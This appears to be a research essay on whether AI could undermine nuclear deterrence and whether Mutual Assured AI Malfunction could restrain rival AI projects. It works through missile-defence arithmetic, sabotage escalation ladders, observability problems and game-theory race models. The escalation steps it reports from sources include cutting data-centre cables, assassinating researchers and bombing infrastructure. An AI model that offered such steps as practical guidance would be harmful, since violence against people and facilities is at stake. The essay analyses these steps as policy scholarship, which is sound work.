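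According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors to defend its territory against long-range missiles, and each has a 55% chance of hitting its target. Suppose A has the same 44 interceptors and 30 of B's warheads are heading toward it. If A fires two interceptors at 14 of the warheads and one at each of the other 16, about ten warheads will get through. If each warhead travels with four decoys that A can't distinguish from it, A faces 150 objects, and about 25 warheads will get through.

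Better interceptors solve only part of this. Wilkening (2000), in *A simple model for calculating ballistic missile defense effectiveness*, separates the chance that an interceptor destroys its target from the chance that the defence detects, tracks and correctly classifies the warhead. If A recognises 90% of warheads and destroys every warhead it recognises, three of the 30 still get through on average. More interceptors wouldn't help. A would need better recognition, which B can make harder by disguising its missile tests so that A's systems learn from misleading data.

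Decoys are B's cheapest counter, and they usually cost less than the interceptors A wastes on them. B can also build weapons that avoid the shield. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that, after several catastrophic failures, Russia tested Burevestnik over a claimed 14,000 kilometres in October 2025, and that the missile is probably still years from deployment.

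### How many warheads would survive?

China is a useful example because its arsenal is mid-sized. Kristensen and Korda, writing for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, estimate that it had about 620 warheads in January 2026. They put Russia's usable stockpile at perhaps 4,400, though the head of US Strategic Command has said about 4,600. The American stockpile is around 3,700, according to *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* in The News.

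Suppose B has 600 warheads in separate places, and A has the same independent chance p of destroying each one. On average 600(1 − p) survive, and the chance that none survives is p⁶⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | About 1 in 23 trillion |
| 99% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99.982% | 0.1 | 90% |

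An attack with a 95% chance of destroying each warhead would be a remarkable military success, but enough warheads would survive to destroy many of A's cities. To have a 90% chance of destroying every warhead, A would need about a 99.98% chance of destroying each one.

Real warheads are kept in fewer than 600 places. If they were in 60 places, ten at each, an attack with a 95% chance of destroying each place would still leave 30 warheads on average, but the chance that none survived would rise to about 5%. Kristensen and Korda think China normally keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, away from their missiles, with perhaps 34 at most ready on deployed forces. A surprise attack would therefore face fewer targets than assumed in the table, though China could move the warheads out of storage in a crisis.

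Independence is the more important assumption, because one event can affect every weapon at once. Suppose A's attack leaves 30 warheads, but A also has a 50% chance of cutting off all the surviving crews from their orders, and the crews have no sealed letters to fall back on. The chance that nobody fires back rises from almost zero to about 50%. To reach 50% through accuracy alone, A would need a 99.88% chance of destroying each warhead, and raising accuracy from 95% to 99% would still leave the chance of no retaliation close to zero.

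A shared failure can ruin A's plan just as easily. Suppose A has reached 99.982% on paper, but there is a 10% chance that it has misunderstood B's command system and that B launches before the attack lands. The chance of complete success falls from 90% to 81%, and even perfect accuracy couldn't raise it above 90%. When the plan fails this way, A may face hundreds of warheads rather than one or two.

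An American missile defence interceptor failed in a test because of a battery problem that was apparently common to every interceptor of the two types then in use, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*. Earlier tests under easier conditions hadn't revealed the problem. A nuclear attacker would have no opportunity to test under realistic conditions.

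### The case that AI could succeed

Pimpale makes the most detailed argument that a disarming strike could become possible, perhaps by the mid-2030s. He thinks physics allows such a strike and that deterrence has lasted because the necessary equipment costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender has the cost advantage. The country leading in AI could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, along with the satellites to find submarines and launchers.

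He also supposes that A attacks in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and their bombers at known airfields, and have only a few submarines at sea. A then mostly doesn't have to search a continent, but it still has to find those submarines and destroy everything else before B can react.

Interceptors would also make A's task much easier by giving it a second chance to destroy each warhead. If the first strike destroyed 99% of the 600 warheads and the interceptors stopped 99% of the rest, the chance that none got through would be about 94%. Without interceptors, A needed 99.98% accuracy to do about as well. This assumes that the strike and the interceptors fail independently, but it shows why Pimpale thinks missile defence makes the plan viable.

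His claim that costs could fall tenfold is less secure. He bases it partly on the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development takes 28 to 48% of spending and administration another 21 to 22%. If AI did all of that work for free, 31 to 51% of the cost would remain, a two- to threefold reduction. A tenfold reduction would also require AI to remove most of the cost of making and launching rockets. Pimpale argues that many components are expensive mainly because of design and testing, which AI could do, but factories, fuel and launch sites would still cost money.

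A large building programme would also be visible. B could hardly miss 100,000 interceptors going into orbit, and Pimpale estimates that A would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead. Winter-Levy is more worried that AI could suddenly get much better at analysing data that the United States already collects. B might not know that its launchers had become easy to find, so it would have no reason to move them. If AI progressed very fast, this period of vulnerability could begin before B had time to adapt.

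### Would a government dare to use it?

Lalwani asks whether a president would simply trust an AI system to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon. That would require confidence that the system had also identified every decoy. Even a president who trusted the system would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons under an untested plan. The United States chose not to attack the Soviet Union even when the Soviets had no atomic bombs.

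People who study nuclear strategy disagree about how close to perfect an attack must be to cancel a rival's deterrent. Most academics think that even a few surviving weapons make nuclear war unacceptable. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes the optimists among them as expecting even a vulnerable arsenal to have a large deterrent effect. US policy has long followed a different approach, damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty.

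Damage limitation makes sense if war is coming anyway. It could also help A in bargaining, but in the earlier example A would accept a 50% risk of war only if its loss fell by nine-tenths. Losses also fall more slowly than the number of warheads, because the first thirty would hit the largest cities.

B can also add targets while A is preparing. Suppose A has 1,200 warheads, each with a 90% chance of destroying its target, and aims two at each of B's 600 warheads. About six of B's warheads survive. If B adds 600 decoys that A can't distinguish from real weapons, A can aim only one warhead at each target, and about 60 of B's real warheads survive. Pimpale replies that B will lose this contest if every weapon it adds costs more than A's response to it. That may be true of silos and submarines, but it's less convincing for netting, empty sheds and trucks carrying fake missiles, which B can make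 without AI.

More warheads also make a deterrent harder to cancel. China loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos, according to a 2025 Pentagon assessment cited by Kristensen and Korda. Even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. But in the simple model above, if an attack destroyed 95% of China's warheads, 50 would survive from an arsenal of 1,000, compared with 30 from an arsenal of 600.

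### Safer from attack, more exposed to accidents

Some ways of protecting a deterrent make accidental war more likely. B can prepare to launch as soon as its sensors report incoming missiles, so that an attack hits empty silos. It can let junior commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. It can also have its forces transmit less to hide them from listening satellites, which makes it harder to correct a mistaken order. None of these measures needs much new technology, so a frightened government could adopt them quickly.

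Warning systems have been wrong before. In 1980, according to Pimpale, the US national security adviser was about a minute from calling the president to report hundreds of incoming missiles when he learned the alarm was false. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for a missile launch.

Suppose a serious false alarm happens every five years. If leaders can wait for confirmation that a bomb has exploded, the chance that they launch by mistake might be 0.1% each time. If they have ten minutes to decide, it might be 2%. Over 20 years, with four false alarms, the shorter decision time raises the risk of accidental war from about 0.4% to almost 8%. B may still prefer this risk to being disarmed, but A's cities are now in greater danger than before A started looking for B's submarines.

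These countries have already moved partly in this direction. Pimpale thinks the United States probably still plans to wait for an actual explosion before launching land-based missiles. Russia announced in 2024 that it might use nuclear weapons if it received reliable information about a mass attack, and China is building up its early-warning system. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

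States may take such steps even if the feared AI capability never works. Promises to keep a human in control of nuclear weapons offer limited reassurance because, as the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out, governments haven't agreed on what the promise means or how to enforce it. Kristensen and Korda assume that nuclear forces now use AI mainly for support work, such as maintenance and training. But a person who has ten minutes to check an AI system's warning may be a weak safeguard.

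### What nuclear weapons don't protect

A secure deterrent protects B's cities and government from destruction, but not everything B cares about. Strategists call one version of this limit the stability-instability paradox. If both sides expect a nuclear war to be ruinous, each may feel freer to attack the other in smaller ways. The Korea Economic Institute's *Reinforcing Deterrence* (2020) applies the idea to North Korea's attacks in 2010, when it sank a South Korean warship and shelled an island without starting a war.

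Even nuclear forces can be targets. Moscow had long warned that a conventional attack on its strategic weapons could bring a nuclear response. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* recounts how Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, still used smuggled drones to destroy strategic bombers deep inside Russia. A state at peace would probably be more cautious than Ukraine, which was already fighting for its survival. But if Russia didn't use nuclear weapons over the loss of bombers, it's hard to believe that a country would use them over a few months' delay to a training run.

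Economic pressure carries even less nuclear risk. American chip controls have probably slowed Chinese AI, but China can't credibly threaten a nuclear attack to get them lifted. When sabotage is covert, the target also has to prove who did it.

Winter-Levy calls the record of sanctions and cyber operations as tools for coercing nuclear states "extremely mixed, to put it very generously". But a state that wants only to delay a rival can do so by withholding chips or corrupting experiments, even if the rival refuses every demand.

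Gradual loss may be the hardest problem for a nuclear deterrent. In the example at the start, B would accept a 20% risk of a war in which it would lose 1,000 to keep an AI programme worth 200. Suppose A never demands the whole programme but causes a series of setbacks that each reduce the programme's value by 10. B would accept only a 1% risk of war to prevent any one of them. After ten setbacks, B has lost half the programme's value without ever having a good reason to threaten nuclear retaliation.

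B could declare in advance that it will treat any attack on its data centres as an attack on its nuclear deterrent. The claim would have some basis if A's lead in AI might eventually let it find B's submarines, but A would have to decide whether to believe B. B might instead decide that nuclear threats are too blunt and target A's AI. Pimpale lists supply-chain disruption, corrupted data and sabotaged training runs among the lagging state's options, and warns that they will work only if B acts before A has trained the systems that B fears.

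## Would the threat of sabotage restrain a rival's AI project?

A state that is falling behind in AI, and doubts that nuclear threats will help, could threaten to sabotage any rival project it finds too dangerous. If the rival believed the threat, it might hold back, and no sabotage would be needed. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal to restrain the great powers with such threats.

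### How MAIM is supposed to work

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China should dare to seek dominance through superintelligence, because each can foresee that the other would sabotage its project. Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence and China is not. The United States might be able to use the system to dominate China, or it might lose control of the system, which could then destroy China along with everyone else. Since either outcome would put China's survival at risk, Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to disable the project while it still can. They expect the United States to treat a Chinese project the same way.

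In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", which they define as "fully autonomous AI research and development". They fear that it could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, so the small gap between American and Chinese models does little to reassure them.

A state would start with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then move to overt cyberattacks. If those failed, it might bomb data centres, and then attack targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down before the next. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists more steps, including hiring criminals to cut a data centre's cables and assassinating leading AI researchers. The last is nuclear explosions high above the United States that would wreck electronics across the continent. Delaney thinks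 China would be far less likely to take the later steps than the earlier ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to keep sabotage from turning into war. Governments would tell each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They would build large data centres far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people, and avoid defending them so heavily that a rival became alarmed. They would also let rivals learn enough to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer chatbots, at first through spying and later through inspections.

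Under MAIM, a state would leave its most valuable project open to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted something similar in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defences so that each could still retaliate. The main difference is that a nuclear power threatens to hit back after an attack, whereas a state under MAIM threatens to attack before its rival finishes the project. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

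### Prediction and recommendation

MAIM is partly a prediction that states will sabotage one another's most dangerous AI projects and partly a recommendation that they make this arrangement more stable. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney criticized the original paper for blurring the two. China might sabotage American projects even if the result was a dangerous mess that nobody would recommend, and a stable balance of threats might be desirable but never come about.

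Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has since quantified the prediction for the case in which the United States leads in AI and China threatens sabotage.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months | 60% |
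| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

The three premises together have a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. Delaney's main doubt about the first is that Chinese leaders may find talk of superintelligence and world domination too speculative to act on. On the second, he thinks the case for sabotage is strong but a government may find it psychologically and institutionally hard to start. On the third, he expects Americans to strongly want to avoid a major war, though hawks could still prevail in Washington.

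Raising all three estimates by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering them by ten gives 15%. Certainty about the first premise would raise the result to only 36%, and certainty about either of the others to 42%, so confirming any single premise would not make the prediction more likely than not. Putting all three at 80% would give 51%.

The result also depends on what counts as success. Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months, but his second premise already includes a six-month delay. By his figures, the chance of that delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. In Schelling's terms, this is the chance that brute force imposes the delay. The 25% includes his third premise, so it is the chance that sabotage also coerces the United States into consenting. Neither number covers the outcome that MAIM's supporters would most like, in which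 the United States slows down in advance because it expects sabotage and China never has to act.

Whether states should want MAIM is harder to put into numbers. Delaney compares a war that turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown by both countries, and an American race to superintelligence that China doesn't interrupt. Someone who thinks developers can't make superintelligence safe without a long pause might accept some risk of military strikes to get that pause, but someone who fears nuclear war most would not.

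### Can a state see what it is supposed to stop?

MAIM requires each government to judge how close the other is to superintelligence. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, expects both to get this wrong. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistake this for a bid for dominance. It might also miss a new kind of model that needs few chips. Satellites can count data centres but can't detect better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its American competitors.

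Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, to use invented figures, that China has 50 large AI projects and only one is dangerous. American analysts have a 90% chance of recognising that one, and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each of the other 49. On average they raise 0.9 correct alarms and 2.45 false ones, so only 27% of their alarms are right. A president who ordered an attack after every alarm would mostly hit harmless projects.

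Arnold also worries that a spy looking for signs of danger could just as easily steal the research, which gives the target reason to treat all spies as thieves. A leading state might also spread false reports that it is behind its rivals to avoid sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would reduce the danger because it asks states to become more open. This reply is only partly convincing, because a government committed to sabotage may respond to a false alarm by starting a war, whereas one with no plan to attack may respond by spending more on its own research. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that frightened governments will plan sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. Their defence therefore depends on that prediction, which Delaney thinks is probably wrong.

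In contrast to proposals to slow the race, Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development of AGI could make the rivalry more stable.

### Where is the line?

AI improves gradually, so a government would find it harder to tell when to act than it would after a nuclear attack. Delaney points out that the United States could make each training run slightly larger than the last and never give China an obvious moment to act. If the forbidden activity is fully autonomous research, China would have to decide whether AI leading 50%, 80% or 95% of the research was close enough to justify sabotage. This uncertainty may already exist, since Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research in August 2026.

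*Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives David Abecassis's own views. He thinks that setting the limit at fully automated research leaves almost no margin for error, because such research could lead to a decisive weapon too quickly for anyone to respond. Setting the limit a little earlier is difficult too, because a model trained to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, whether or not its developers intended that. They can then improve the model further by giving it new tools after training.

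Abecassis also finds the original proposal circular. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state that can't yet see what its rival is doing has no reliable way to decide when to carry out the threat. It might have to threaten something unrelated to AI instead, which starts to look like blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help would be a clear enough reason to act. They say most forecasts put the time from such a fleet to superintelligence at months to years, not days. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise limit. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to bring down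 the American power grid. If verbal warnings fail, a state can use a small act of sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far.

The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks. China loses nothing in peacetime by leaving the American grid alone, so it can stay well clear of a vague limit. An AI company, however, wants to do the research that the threat is meant to deter. Staying well clear of the limit would mean giving up useful work that China might have tolerated, but working close to the limit risks crossing it by accident.

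Abecassis would rather restrict something easier to see, such as the factories that make advanced chips or the concentration of those chips in data centres. Inspectors could check these, and a rival would have time to respond to a violation. But this would demand much more, because it would hold back harmless and valuable uses of AI along with the dangerous ones.

### Hidden and hardened projects

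A developer that expects sabotage can make its project harder to find or destroy. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that it could divide training among many sites or move underground. RAND's Michael Mazarr and two colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, have argued that the threat isn't credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr summarises their argument that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

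Hendrycks and Khoja think the attacker's task is easier than that. The largest projects need billions of dollars' worth of equipment, in buildings so big and hot that a developer can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax. They also say the supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but that would take time and money it wanted for research. The threat of sabotage could therefore slow a project even if no attack succeeds.

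This reply fits today's data centres better than those a frightened government might build in five years. It also explains why the two camps give such different advice. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to limit how much they protect their AI projects so that threats of sabotage continue to work. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its AI systems so that no one can gain by attacking them. Frelinger and Mueller propose much the same in their AGI Rideout strategy.

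Delaney writes that a supporter of MAIM might have to accept less than the highest level of cybersecurity in the United States, so that China could see what American developers were doing and stop them with hackers instead of missiles. Criminals and smaller states could exploit the same weaknesses. Washington would also have to persuade private companies to leave their most valuable property easier to steal.

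### Is the threat of delay enough?

Sabotage usually delays a programme without ending it, as the earlier calculations about repeated cyberattacks suggested. Abecassis has seen the same thing in exercises where people play the American and Chinese governments. The players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects. He hadn't yet seen spying, cyberattacks or even bombing stop AI development altogether, though he accepts that he has seen only a few exercises.

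Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raise the more basic difficulty that a state giving up its AI project to avoid sabotage loses roughly as much as it would if the sabotage succeeded. If the project is worth 100, the state loses all 100 by giving it up. If it continues and faces a 90% chance of losing everything, it loses 90 on average, so it might as well continue.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence, because a threat can steer a rival away from the riskiest methods. The arithmetic supports this if the demand is small enough. If the developer would lose only 30 by keeping people in charge of its research, and would still lose 90 by refusing, it should obey, as long as it believes that obeying would end the sabotage. But a demand about research methods is one of the hardest to check from outside, and the rival would lose much more by obeying a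 demand that is easy to check, such as closing a data centre.

### Could sabotage lead to war?

Wildeford and Delaney think a state could deter its rivals from sabotage. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If Chinese leaders took that seriously, they might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. MAIM would then fail because China would never carry out its threat of sabotage.

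The threat of sabotage could also fail to deter a rival and lead to violence. In an earlier commentary that Mazarr quotes, he and his RAND colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's research almost to the point of paranoia. They added that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might be able to block the attack. That state would therefore have reason to finish quickly, and its rival would have reason to strike before it did.

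Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence creates this danger with or without their proposal. They see a bid for total dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They expect governments to come to accept this view, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. A known order of steps from mild to severe should also give frightened governments alternatives to immediate war.

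That depends on both governments ranking the steps the same way. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so an attack could seem more hostile than the attacker intended. China might cut the power to a data centre as a warning, and Washington might take it for the start of an invasion of Taiwan.

Secrecy poses a related problem. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if the victim can't identify the saboteur, which is true when the aim is just to make projects fail. But a saboteur who wants to send a message has to admit to the attack, or at least let the rival guess who did it, and so loses much of the protection that secrecy gave against retaliation.

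### Two models of the race

Two recent papers use game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, to model how states would behave in such a race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a game that the United States and China play once. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth to both countries, but they end up sabotaging each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting against the other, no matter what the other does. The invented payoffs below have that structure, with the American result listed first.

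| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
| United States sabotages | 12, 2 | 5, 5 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 12 by sabotaging it and 10 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 5 by doing the same and 2 by cooperating. China faces the same payoffs, so both sabotage and get 5, though both would get 10 by cooperating.

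The result depends on the assumption that a country gains by sabotaging a peaceful rival. If lost trade or the risk of retaliation cut the payoff for doing so from 12 to 9, neither country would have a reason to break an existing peace. Root finds that competition becomes fiercer if AI might bring "wonder weapons", if the countries can strike first, or if they play the game repeatedly. The last finding is a little surprising, because repeated play often helps people cooperate by letting them punish cheating later. But he also finds that growing dangers to both countries, such as a loss of control over AI, could create conditions for cooperation.

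Supporters of MAIM hope that expecting sabotage will make both countries hold back. But in Root's simplest game, both countries can foresee sabotage and carry it out anyway.

A different model is less hopeful about shared danger. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a race that is already under way. Let V be the value of AGI to the country that deploys it first, π the chance that the system is safe, D the damage to each country if it isn't, and I the cost of deploying it. If the winner takes everything, the country that deploys first can expect

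πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the country that waits can expect

−(1 − π)D

A country that waits suffers the same disaster if its rival's system goes wrong, so the damage cancels out when it compares waiting with going first. The benefit of going first is πV − I.

With invented values of 100 for V, 60% for π, 500 for D and 6 for I, the first country to deploy expects to lose 146 and the waiting country 200. Both would be better off if nobody deployed the system, but each would rather go first than second. If the damage is ten times larger, the expected losses are 1,946 and 2,000. The gap is still 54, so a worse disaster doesn't weaken the incentive to go first. Tan calls the cases where countries deploy AGI despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". With the original values of π, D and I, it covers every V between 10 and about 343.

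Nuclear deterrence works differently in his model because a state that doesn't attack can expect to survive. The damage from a failed first strike then counts fully against attacking, so a more destructive war gives the state a stronger reason to wait.

Tan also finds that a country has a stronger incentive to race when it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If it thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%, the benefit of going first rises from 54 to 104. A larger disaster would then increase the incentive to race, because the country believes that winning would make the disaster less likely.

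Tan's main result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy its system if the other country holds back. Suppose there is instead a chance h that the rival's project doesn't go ahead. The benefit of going first becomes

πV − I − h(1 − π)D

or 54 − 200h with the original numbers. Holding back is now better if h is above 27%. With ten times the damage, h has to exceed only 2.7%. The size of the disaster matters again as soon as restraint has some chance of preventing it. Sabotage could supply that chance, and so could an agreement. This version leaves out the possibility that the rival sabotages the first country's own launch, which would also change the benefit of racing.

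*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, an earlier RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, presents a model in which cooperation can be stable when the expected harm from unsafe AGI is greater than the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference between their result and his to timing. In their game, the countries can choose restraint before the race begins, while in his each assumes that the other is already racing. If he is right, a government that wants shared danger to restrain its rival should try to reach an agreement early.

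### What bombing has achieved

States have used physical attacks to delay weapons programmes. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Iraq lost that route to a bomb but began a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the attack increased the long-term danger of an Iraqi bomb. Inspectors dismantled the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

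Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites in June 2025 but did not eliminate its nuclear programme. In the following weeks, American estimates of how long the bombing had delayed the programme ranged from a few months, in a leaked preliminary intelligence assessment, to about two years, in a Pentagon statement.

A copy of a trained model is much easier to hide than uranium or centrifuges, which would make an AI project easier to restart than a nuclear programme, but losing chips that the developer couldn't replace would make it harder. The attack on Osirak also suggests that an attack can make a modest programme urgent. This effect would be smaller for the United States and China, which already treat AI as urgent.

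In March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Wildeford and Delaney had earlier described missile strikes on data centres as "beyond the pale" under existing norms, and Iran's attack weakens that claim. But it is poor evidence of whether China would bomb an American data centre in peacetime, or how long such an attack would delay a large AI project. Delaney thought strikes on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan.

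### Attacking before the balance shifts

At its most extreme, the fear behind MAIM can lead to preventive war, which a state fights because it expects to be much weaker later, even if its rival has no immediate plan to attack. Such a state faces the same commitment problem that the Baruch Plan posed for Stalin.

Suppose two states are in a dispute worth 100. State B has an even chance of winning a war today and would lose 20 from the fighting either way, so war is worth 30 to it. By waiting, it can expect a settlement worth 50 if the balance of power stays the same, but only 20 if its rival pulls ahead. B should therefore fight only if it thinks its rival has more than a two-thirds chance of pulling ahead. If a nuclear threat raises B's losses from fighting to 45, war is worth only 5, and B should wait even if it is certain to be overtaken.

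B has more reason to fight if it thinks being overtaken would be ruinous. If B values being overtaken at −100, it should fight once the chance of that exceeds 30%, despite the greater harm from war. A belief that superintelligence brings total domination could therefore cause a war even if the belief is wrong.

Mazarr thinks a government is unlikely to face a sudden choice between war and subjugation, because AI will probably advance through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. He accepts that perceptions matter as much as reality, but says that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual. A gradual decline could still end in subjugation, though the weaker state would have time to adjust at each step.

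A state that is about to fall behind also has several options besides war. Delaney suggests that China might be confident that it could catch up quickly or steal the leader's model, and so have no need to attack. It could also offer to limit its own AI in return for American limits, or sabotage the American project to gain time. Russia has fewer of these options because its AI industry is weak. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a country might prefer war if it lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting their development.

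### What inspections would add

Inspections could make threats less dangerous by reducing false alarms. In the example of 50 Chinese projects, American analysts had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless one, and only 27% of their alarms were correct. If inspections cut that chance to 0.5%, about 79% of the alarms would be correct. China would also have more reason to obey a demand, because it could show it had complied.

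Hendrycks and Khoja mention checking where advanced chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres, and call the research early but promising. They think threats have to come first, because governments won't accept intrusive inspections without a strong reason. Mazarr would instead have the United States and China begin by formally promising not to attack each other's AI projects, and support those promises with better intelligence and greater openness. He admits that the promises alone would not be enough, because the two countries trust each other so little.

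Inspectors can check only what they know about. Delaney warns that even a working balance of threats might end if one country secretly tried to reach superintelligence. Tan has a similar concern about the last stage of a race. Verification may have slowed everyone down by then, but a country close to the finish could still gain a great deal by breaking out. He proposes that the winner share its gains. In his model, if the loser received 45% of the prize, the benefit of going first in the earlier example would fall from 54 to zero. But this brings back the commitment problem, because the winner would have to keep its promise after it had become the stronger side.

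The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk about AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. In a statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments were due to hold their next exchange by November.

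A channel of this kind gives neither country the right to enter the other's data centres, but it could help in a case like Arnold's, in which American officials see China stockpiling chips and don't know why. They could ask before deciding what to do, though they couldn't check the answer.
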